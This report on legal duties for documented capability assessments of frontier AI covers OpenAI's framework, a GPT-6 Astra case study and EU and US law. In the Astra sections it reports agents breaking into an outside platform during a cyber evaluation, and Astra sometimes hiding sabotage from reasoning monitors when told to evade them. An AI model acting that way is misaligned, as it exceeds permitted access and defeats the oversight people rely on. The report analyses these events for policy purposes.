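# Process-based requirements for documented capability assessments before frontier AI training or release

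## What is a documented capability assessment, and what does a process duty require?

A documented capability assessment is a written account of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do in a dangerous area, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. It includes the tests, their results and the developer's analysis. Developers of the most capable models began writing these assessments voluntarily, and laws in California and the European Union now require parts of the practice. These laws mostly do not specify what the tests must show.

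A process duty is a legal duty to carry out and document stated steps, whatever those steps find. In food safety, for example, a cannery must list the ways its product could poison someone, choose a heating time that deals with each, and log every batch. An outcome rule concerns the result, such as a ban on selling tins that contain more than a set amount of a toxin. Bans on release above some limit and liability for harm done are also outcome rules. A cannery can satisfy either kind of rule while breaking the other, because it may keep perfect logs and still ship a bad tin, or keep no logs and ship good tins for years.

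### Frontier models, capability and risk

Process duties in AI fall mainly on the developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined them as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They chose the word "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. A law that covered only models with proven dangerous capabilities would apply too late to require anyone to look for them.

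A lawmaker therefore needs another way to pick out the models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with those whose training uses more than some very large amount of computation, or compute. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use, whereas test scores exist only once there is a model to test. They conceded that the proxy is crude, because better data or better algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute, and they thought their own definition too imprecise for a statute. A compute threshold is best used to decide who has to do an assessment, since it gives very little indication of what the assessment will find.

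A capability is something the model can do. A risk is a judgement of how likely and how severe harm is, given the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the people who can use it. Suppose a model can write working attacks on a common web browser. The risk is higher if the developer posts the model online for anyone to download and modify than if it trains the model to refuse requests for such attacks and gives the unrestricted version only to a few vetted security teams, but the capability is the same in both cases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tests models and what it does with the results, makes the same distinction and adds that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability.

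A high score in a capability test does not by itself mean that release would be dangerous, and a judgement that the risk is low may rest on safeguards that the test did not cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, excludes safeguard testing from its scope.

### The chain from danger to decision

In the full process, the developer names the dangers, sets capability thresholds, tests the model, analyses the results, decides what to do, records the decision, reports it and revises the assessment when the facts change. A particular law may require only some of these steps. OpenAI's safety framework, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, contains all of them and is therefore a useful guide, though it is not a statute.

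To name the dangers, a developer builds a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to a particular harm. OpenAI tracks an area closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Three areas qualified in the 2025 version of its framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

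OpenAI then writes down capability thresholds for each area, which are levels at which stated safeguards or restrictions apply. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" when it presents a meaningful risk of opening a new kind of route with no ready precedent. A High model needs suitable security during development and adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

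Testing begins with automated evaluations. For each one, a score set in advance indicates that the model may have crossed a threshold. Slower work can follow, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common designs. Testers can compare a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe enough. They can check whether the model has a skill that would-be attackers need but currently lack, such as troubleshooting in a biology laboratory. Or they can simulate a large part of an attack, for instance by giving novices a harmless substitute for the task, letting only some of them use the model, and comparing how many in each group succeed.

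A capability assessment depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its strongest settings, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later get the model to do.

The scores go into a Capabilities Report, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders, weighs together with other evidence, including doubts about the tests. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out how harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. For major releases, OpenAI then publishes a model report, called a system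 card, with the scope of testing, the results and its reasons, though it may redact or summarise this information. OpenAI may reopen the assessment if there is a significant change in how people can use the model or if elicitation methods improve.

Assessments that developers write for regulators follow much the same order. A template from METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, is based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It starts with risk identification and risk analysis, followed by a "risk acceptance determination", in which the developer decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and then safety and security measures.

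A duty can attach to the chain at four points.

| Point in time | What there is to assess | What the developer can still hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans, forecasts and results from earlier models | The training run itself |
| During training | Checkpoints, meaning saved intermediate versions | Further or larger runs |
| Before internal use | A working model with access to company tools | Use by staff and by automated systems |
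| Before release | The model together with its intended safeguards | Public access, or parts of it |

Later stages in the table provide better evidence but leave the developer fewer options. At the first stage there is no new model to test, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that even an early checkpoint may give uninformative benchmark results before fine-tuning. Internal use is easy to overlook, but a company can run a model on its own research for a long time before the public sees it. A model that is good at breaking into systems can do harm from inside the company, even without a malicious customer.

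### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI's assessment of its model GPT-6 Astra is an example of the chain, and the public part took less than a month. Under the framework's existing written threshold, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

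On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached High but not Critical. Before the assessment was complete, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls and extended monitoring to all agentic uses of the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

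The 2025 text was blunter, in that it required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. In August OpenAI stopped part of the work and continued the part that met the new controls. That may well be consistent with that requirement, since the designation was still provisional and the new controls could count as the missing standards. But OpenAI both wrote the rule and judged whether it had complied.

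OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until August 28. The capability assessment was only one of two reasons OpenAI gave. The other was an incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an outside platform for open-source AI, during a cyber evaluation. Astra played no part in that incident, and OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to it.

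On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as the first of its models to meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI discounted that score because the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. It then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two zero-days.

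The most direct evidence came from experts who had Astra work on real software without hints. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke out of a browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours, on a build that turned out to lack some production defences, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account in less than 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It is debatable whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

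OpenAI found the capability Critical but judged the risk low enough for release. It pointed to new safeguards, including training that led Astra to refuse 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model past its restrictions), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also limited Astra's use for advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

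OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, contains at least one finding that weighs against the release. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could sometimes hide sabotage from the systems that read its written reasoning, which are among the safeguards OpenAI relied on. The company responded that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions in the first place. It kept revising the system card through September, correcting some misconfigured health scores and adding a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

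### What the company chose and what the law required

Most of this was OpenAI's choice. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company picked the areas to track, wrote the Critical threshold, selected the tests, paused the work and restricted access. OpenAI describes the framework as including practices beyond current legal requirements. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its duties in California and the EU.

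California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and then follow it, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, told *Fortune*, which published the article, that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The legal force comes from the requirement to follow the framework, because a company that departs from its published procedure can be penalized up to $1 million per violation.

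The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI departed from its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May. In the framework, OpenAI committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini found no such tiers in the system cards for Astra or the two GPT-5.6 releases before it. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. The Astra card has long sections on whether the model stays within its instructions, so the complaint is more about missing tier assignments than missing evidence.

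A regulator could address that complaint through procedural review, which checks whether the developer took and recorded the required steps. A building inspector does this when she confirms that an engineer's signed load calculation was on file before construction began. In a substantive review, she would examine the calculation and judge for herself whether it supports constructing the building. Comparing Astra's system card with the published framework is procedural review, so a finding for or against OpenAI would not establish whether Astra was safe to release.

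The value of process duties therefore depends on three questions. Can a regulator or court enforce them by reviewing procedure when the developer wrote much of that procedure? How do they compare with rules about outcomes, which target harm directly but require someone to specify in advance how much harm is too much? And what standard must the evidence meet for an outsider to learn anything about a model from a complete file?

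## Why require evidence instead of setting a limit on outcomes?

A limit on outcomes would define how much danger is too much and punish any developer whose model exceeds it. The main argument for starting with a duty to test and document models is that nobody yet knows where to set that limit or how to tell whether a model exceeds it, and testing and documentation would produce some of the missing knowledge. Some critics think governments should require very little of developers until the evidence of danger improves. Others think the law should not let a developer go ahead if it can't tell whether its model is safe.

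### The argument from missing evidence

Supporters of waiting for more evidence won an important victory in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from frontier models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of such harm, and he called for an approach based on empirical evidence in his veto message. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that setting a high bar for evidence can prevent the evidence from ever arising.

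The argument for requiring evidence starts from the premise that the existing evidence is a skewed sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft launched its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the choices that had led to it. Ease of measurement also skews the record. A developer can easily spot a model insulting an ethnic group and train it to stop, but subtler prejudices survive the training and are harder to detect. Finally, a harm without precedent leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

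Some dangers may get more attention than they deserve, because incidents such as a chatbot threatening people make headlines. But the argument requires only that a lack of evidence of harm is a poor reason for confidence when the people who know the most about a system decide what everyone else learns about it.

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. They argue that ignorance about AI can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, because limiting what developers may do requires carefully weighing costs and benefits. The same ignorance is a reason to adopt process regulation, because it is a way to learn more about AI.

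The last premise is that process rules impose a small enough burden to justify adopting them before anyone has proved that they are needed. For example, a law might require companies to register every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If legislators set that threshold badly, some companies will fill in forms unnecessarily, a risk that Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible" compared with the dangers at stake. A badly drawn ban may keep a harmless product from everyone who would have used it.

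They conclude from this that the first goal of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and they list 15 measures. Nine are duties to document things like internal risk assessments, independent assessments, computing resources or shutdown procedures. Others would give authorities the unredacted documents and let courts compare a defendant's records with those of its peers.

The claim about cost holds better for registration than for much of this list, since an independent assessment of a frontier model takes skilled people, secure access and time. A compute threshold can also wrongly leave models out. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding but probably fell below the commonly proposed threshold of 10^26 operations. If a register misses such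 a model, the developer has no registration expense, but the government learns nothing about the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach duties to companies instead, for instance by annual spending on AI research. They still share the aim of reducing uncertainty about the risks, which they call "arguably the chief task, at least for now".

### How high a bar, and for which policies?

Casper and colleagues direct much of their criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors. It proposed that governments pursue "highly committal policy" only for risks that "meet a high evidentiary standard". It also set four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that posed by older tools such as search engines.

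The milestones are hard to disagree with, but Casper and colleagues complain that nobody could tell when governments had reached them. A public database of AI risks arguably met one of them before the article appeared. A condition nobody can verify is a convenient reason for delay, and they compare it to the calls for more research that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to hold off regulation for years. They also object that the article omitted the industry ties of five of its authors. Readers were entitled to know about those ties, but the ties don't show whether the proposed standard is right.

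The two positions are largely compatible. Bommasani's group asked for a high bar only for highly committal policy, and a duty to write down test results commits a government to rather little. By mid-2025 the group was urging governments to speed up the production of evidence. It wanted them to require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. It was more cautious about testing before release, for which it recommended incentives rather than a requirement.

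Experts and policymakers still disagree about whether a compulsory assessment, perhaps by an outsider and perhaps before training, is a small enough burden to justify on present evidence. Strictly requiring proof of marginal risk first would be circular, because a government would be waiting, possibly for a long time, for the results of experiments it had not yet required. Measuring what a model adds takes experiments such as the trials with novices, and before release only the developer and those it gives access to the model can run them.

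### Two objections: burden and the slippery slope

Developers may object that 15 new duties are too much. Casper and colleagues answer that documentation is generally far less burdensome than limits on what developers may do, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items. But if the leading companies already do the work, a law requiring it yields little new evidence from them. The law would instead stop them from dropping the practice when competition intensifies, and extend it to developers that never adopted it, for whom the burden would not be trivial.

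Paperwork is probably the smaller part of the cost of a process requirement. For a company in a close race, delaying its best model by a few weeks could easily cost more than the salaries of everyone who wrote the assessment report. If anyone acts on the report's findings, some costly delays will follow.

The second objection is that process rules lead to stricter ones. Documented dangers could give regulators a reason to impose new restrictions, or plaintiffs a reason to sue. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that it would happen because the information persuaded people, and that it would be strange to try to protect a democratic society from its own access to information.

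That reply is good only so far as evidence moves legislators, and other things move them too. Once a government has an agency, a register and a legal definition of a covered model, it can add a prohibition with a short amendment, which a legislature could pass after a scandal without reading any of the developers' files. The files would also be one-sided, because process duties make developers record dangers and not benefits. On the other hand, good tests may show that a feared danger is small and give the government grounds to relax. The slope could also run in the opposite direction, since a legislature might pass a documentation law, consider the problem dealt with and never come back to it.

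### When should firms write their own plans?

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes an action, such as installing a particular filter. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum level of emissions. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires firms to analyse their own hazards and devise their own controls, often with a duty to record and revise them. Process duties for AI developers are management-based rules.

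The best kind of rule depends on what the government can easily find out. If it can measure the result, it can set a limit and let firms find the least expensive way to meet it. If firms have similar operations and stable technology, it can work out a good method once and prescribe it to all of them. If it can do neither, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based regulation, because the firms then know much more than the government about how to reduce the harm. American meat inspectors, for example, used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the government therefore began requiring each plant to identify and control the points in its own process where contamination could occur.

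Coglianese and Lazer stress that the benefits are only potential. The regulator needs at least a general idea of what it wants to achieve, and it must get firms to use their superior knowledge for the public's purposes as well as their own.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the theory to AI. They think AI has too many uses and changes too fast for regulators to set its path in advance, as a guardrail does for cars. For instance, a ban on racial variables won't stop a model from discriminating if the model can pick up the same pattern from zip codes. They prefer a leash, meaning a duty on the firm to keep watching the system and correcting it. Regulators can combine the two, for example by requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks about self-harm, while leaving the search for less obvious dangers to the developer's own risk management.

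Their examples include self-driving cars, social media and software for sorting job applicants. Frontier developers are a much narrower group. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten in the United States, and these companies build their models in broadly similar ways. Variety among firms is therefore a weaker reason to let developers write the plan here than it is for AI in general. The main reasons are the speed of change, which Coglianese and Lazer also count as a form of variety, the many uses of a single model, and the difficulty of measuring outcomes. If training methods stabilized, or someone found a reliable measure of catastrophic risk, the case for this approach would be weaker.

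Even the leading theorists of this type of regulation don't treat it as sufficient. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash (2005) thought its results were unlikely to be significant or reliable enough for environmental protection to rely mainly on it. Coglianese and Crum expect some firms to follow the required steps without real effort unless somebody audits them.

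### A ceiling on risk

Outcome rules for AI set a ceiling on risk, impose a ban or licence, or assign liability after harm. A ceiling is the most direct. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set an acceptable level for each kind of risk and that developers prove they are below it. Its illustrative ceilings are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons that cause a major global security risk, 1 in 100,000 for systems that escape human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The idea comes from fields such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

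The argument for a ceiling is about who should bear the consequences of ignorance. In high-risk industries the manufacturer usually has to show that its product is safe enough, and Wasil and colleagues treat a poor understanding of a system as itself a source of risk. They also cite Challenger, but draw a different lesson, that a fault nobody understands is a reason to stop, however many launches have gone well. They would hold back when evidence is missing, whereas Casper and colleagues would collect it. David Krueger is an author of both papers, so the two views can evidently be combined, and a government could collect evidence now in order to set ceilings later.

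The difficulty is proving that a very small risk is small. As an illustration, suppose a developer runs n independent trials of a model and sees no harm in any of them. If the true rate of harm is p per trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and for 1 in 100,000 it needs about 300,000. If there is a single failure, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires roughly 47,000 trials.

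Those figures are optimistic because they assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking a model the same question 30,000 times is closer to one trial than to 30,000, and a determined attacker will look for an approach that the testers missed. Testers also can't run a trial of an actual pandemic. They have to test a substitute, such as whether a model can help with one step toward causing one, and then judge how likely that step is to lead to disaster, which the figures don't measure.

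Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of a rare accident without watching a reactor for 10,000 years, because they can combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts they know from long experience. No one can yet divide a language model into parts with similarly well-known failure rates. Wasil and colleagues would accept other evidence, including studies of a model's internal workings and of how the developer trained it. But they conceded in 2024 that one prominent approach to studying a model's internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen the case that a model is safe.

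The ceilings also need a unit. Wasil and colleagues don't specify in their illustrative table whether 1 in 100,000 applies to each model, each year or the whole industry. If 20 models each carry that risk, the combined risk is about 1 in 5,000. A strictly applied numerical ceiling would therefore stop frontier development if adopted today, which some of its supporters would welcome. If the ceiling were applied loosely, experts would be left to make a judgement and attach a number to it.

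### Bans and licences

A ban on large models avoids the need to estimate risk. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper addressed to the governments at the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, proposes a worldwide cap of 10^24 operations on the training of any AI system, with an exception for a single international research body. This cap limits an input rather than an outcome, but it has the same purpose as a ban on dangerous models, and an inspector with access to the computing records can check compliance.

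That simplicity has serious drawbacks. Miotti's cap is a hundredth of the threshold at which SB 1047 only required a developer to write a safety plan and take reasonable care. The cap would rule out many harmless models along with any dangerous ones, and it would have to fall as developers learned to get more out of each operation. Whether the cap is worth these drawbacks depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. Miotti, who works at the campaign group Control AI, considers extinction a serious possibility within years, and on that assumption the loss of useful products matters little.

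A licence is more selective than a ban. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some versions even develop it, until a regulator has examined the evidence of its safety and agreed. *Certified Safe* (2024) contains a detailed scheme of this kind for frontier AI, based on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft:

1. Before training a model above a compute threshold, the developer applies for authorisation. It submits a timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities will develop, and security measures that the regulator can verify.
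2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card that states the permitted uses and the safety measures that must continue.

The drug scandal that opens this report also shows why a process duty must require the right test. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company put a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug on the American market. Its laboratory had tested the product for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A duty only to test and keep records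 would have made no difference, since Massengill could have filed its flavour tests.

*Certified Safe* gives two reasons to think approval would suit frontier AI: there are few models to examine, and developers build them in a fairly standard sequence. This similarity between developers therefore strengthens the argument for licences, though it weakens the one for management-based regulation. The report also cites American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2022 despite more than ten million flights a year.

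But aircraft regulators know a great deal about why planes crash. For AI, the scheme's main obstacles include writing a complete list of requirements and designing tests that reliably show whether a model meets them. The report therefore lists better tests among its most urgent recommendations. A licensing agency needs all the evidence that a process duty would produce, as well as staff who can judge it and the authority to refuse a license. Without good tests, the agency may approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence, or hold back a safe one because no official wants to be responsible for approving it.

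Delay matters more in AI than in aviation. The 1938 drug law gave officials 60 days to object to a new product, and a 1962 amendment raised this to 180. If a 60-day review had started when OpenAI rated Astra Critical, two days before release, it could have run until the end of October. The two sides mainly disagree about whether this would have been a loss or a sensible precaution. Internal use is another problem, which *Certified Safe* lists among its enforcement challenges.

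### Liability after harm

Under liability rules, a developer pays for the harm it causes, and that prospect is supposed to make it careful. The regulator doesn't have to set a ceiling or approve a test beforehand, and the developer, which knows most about its model, decides which precautions are worthwhile. Liability can also cover dangers that no legislator thought of. SB 1047 relied partly on liability. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill would have required reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and let California's attorney general seek damages if a failure of care led to such harm.

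Liability can work well for ordinary accidents, but very large harms exceed what any defendant can pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a release has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm and that a court could recover only $20 billion from the developer.

- Expected harm: 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion.
- Expected liability: 1% × $20 billion = $0.2 billion.

Now suppose a safeguard would remove the danger completely at a cost of $0.5 billion. It is worth buying for society because it would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion. A developer that considers only its own money would refuse, because the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by only $0.2 billion. The gap widens if victims might fail to prove where the harm came from. If they have an even chance of winning in court, the developer's expected liability drops to $0.1 billion.

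Richer developers have more to lose from liability, and compulsory insurance could increase the compensation available to victims. But neither is enough for the large-scale harms that frontier AI laws mostly address, since no payment can restore tens of thousands of lives. Courts also learn about the risk only after the harm has happened. Until then, liability gives a developer some reason to investigate its model, but also some reason not to write down what it finds. A process duty complements liability by requiring the developer to create a record while there is still time to act on it.

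### Is an unsafe release still lawful?

The most serious complaint about process duties is that a developer can comply and still release a dangerous model. Miotti makes this point about voluntary safety frameworks, under which development continues unless tests show that a model is dangerous. Miotti argues that in high-risk industries, an activity is presumed dangerous until it is shown to be safe. Making such a framework a legal duty would answer some of Miotti's other criticisms, such as the lack of oversight and enforcement, but development would still be allowed by default. If the law requires only that a developer assess the risk and record its decision, a developer could comply by recording that it judged the risk to be high and released the model.

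How much this matters depends on how a developer would respond to an unfavorable assessment result. In Coglianese and Lazer's model of a regulated firm, planning costs the firm C, and carrying out the plan brings it a net gain M, which may be negative. The firm learns M only by planning. Without regulation, it will plan if the gain it expects is greater than C, and it will carry out the plan if M is positive.

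Some firms don't plan because they expect too little from it, even though they would find improvements worth making. For them, a duty to plan is enough. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is based on this theory. It requires factories that use large quantities to draw up plans for using less, but doesn't require them to follow the plans or publish them. But if the remedy would cost a firm more than it gains, the firm will learn this from its analysis and won't carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common case a regulator has to require both the planning and the action.

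Testing may reveal a jailbreak that the developer can fix in a day, and it will probably do so without further prompting because an embarrassing failure is bad for business. Testing may also reveal that a safe release needs another six months of work while a competitor is about to launch. A pure process duty works well for the jailbreak but poorly when safety requires a long delay, and the gravest risks are more likely to need such a costly remedy.

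Requiring developers to carry out whatever plans they have written is not enough. Coglianese and Lazer warn that if government enforces voluntary plans without requiring any planning, firms may stop planning or conceal the options that would cost them most. A law that binds AI developers to their own safety frameworks should therefore also set requirements for what those frameworks contain, because otherwise developers would face the least legal risk by promising the least.

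### From principles to rules, and from findings to duties

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with detailed rules, such as a requirement to follow a particular testing protocol. This choice is separate from the one between process and outcome requirements, since a process duty can be as vague as "assess the risks adequately" or can specify the test. Detailed rules are easier to enforce and make developers' obligations clearer, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new circumstances but leave more room for argument about what counts as compliance.

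Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific as knowledge accumulates. They list seven assumptions behind this advice, including that safety practices are still immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They say that relying more on rules may be better if those assumptions are wrong.

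The most delicate assumption in the case for starting with principles is that a regulator with limited expertise and access to information is still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible, much as an editor can find holes in an article she couldn't have written, but the editor has to see the article. A regulator that receives only a summary of the tests can't supervise closely, and without close supervision the developer decides what a broad principle means. Starting with principles is therefore reasonable only if supervision begins at the same time.

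Combining process and outcome rules can deal with part of the remaining problem. The developer carries out a documented assessment, and a specified finding requires it to address the danger. American food safety rules already work this way. A meat plant analyses its own hazards and sets its own limits, but if a batch exceeds one of them, the plant must find the cause and keep any contaminated product off the market. OpenAI's framework similarly links ratings to safeguards, and a statute could make that link legally binding and take the choice of threshold away from the company. SB 1047 combined the two kinds of rule more loosely, with safety plans before release and damages if a lack of care led to disaster.

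People who disagree about the danger can still support a hybrid law. Someone who doubts that models will ever help build biological weapons should expect the duty never to apply, and so gives up little by supporting it. The government has to choose a capability that would justify stronger safeguards and a test that detects it, rather than estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Those choices are still difficult, but considerably easier than proving a rate of 1 in 100,000.

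The weakness is that if a positive result means months of delay, developers have a reason not to look very hard, and a short test with poor elicitation is the profitable choice. A legislature could reduce this incentive by applying the duty whenever a developer can't rule the capability out, as OpenAI did provisionally with Astra in August 2026. A weak test rules out very little, so the developer would have to run a better one to avoid the safeguards. This shifts part of the burden of proof to the developer, as Wasil and colleagues want, without requiring anyone to calculate the overall risk. It would also cause more false alarms and disputes over how much testing it takes to rule a capability out.

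The table compares the instruments in their simple forms.

| Instrument | Information needed | When it applies | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process duty | Whom to cover and which steps to require | Before training, internal use or release | Testing, staff time and some delay | A complete file for an unsafe model |
| Risk ceiling | An acceptable level of risk and a way to estimate it | Before training or release | Very extensive testing | A ban in practice, or a guess with a number attached |
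| Ban above a compute limit | A limit that inspectors can check | Before training | Loss of useful, harmless models | Dangerous models below the limit |
| Licence | A full list of requirements and staff who can judge the evidence | Before training and release | Delay and a large agency | Approval based on the wrong tests, or excessive caution |
| Liability | Proof of harm, its cause and usually fault | After harm | Lawsuits and uncertainty for developers | Damages larger than the developer can pay |
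| Hybrid | A trigger and a reliable test for it | When an assessment reaches the trigger | Testing, then safeguards or delay | Weak tests that avoid the trigger |

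## Which laws now require documented assessments, and what must they contain?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to assess severe risks and document the results. None of these laws sets a numerical limit on risk or makes every developer wait for official approval before release. The EU's rules are the most demanding: they require a detailed file on each model, and signatories to the accompanying code of practice commit not to proceed if they judge the risk unacceptable. The American state laws mainly require published summaries. Under them, a developer that finds its model dangerous must stop the release only if its own safety framework promises to do so.

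### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that stems from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A provider is a company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

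Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan their compute in advance, so the notice can fall due before training has finished. A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, so it can reach a small but very capable model that a compute threshold would miss.

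Article 53 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model, and to keep it up to date. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. For models with systemic risk, an annex to the Act also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategy and results, the criteria and metrics, and any adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses.

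Article 55 requires the provider to do the work that the file describes. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

The duty to mitigate risks is the closest Article 55 comes to requiring an outcome. A developer that recorded a grave danger and released the model without addressing it would breach the article. But the Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, and the code of practice leaves that decision to the developer for each model.

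### What signatories of the EU code must write down

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter expands Article 55's brief wording into a sequence of documents and decisions.

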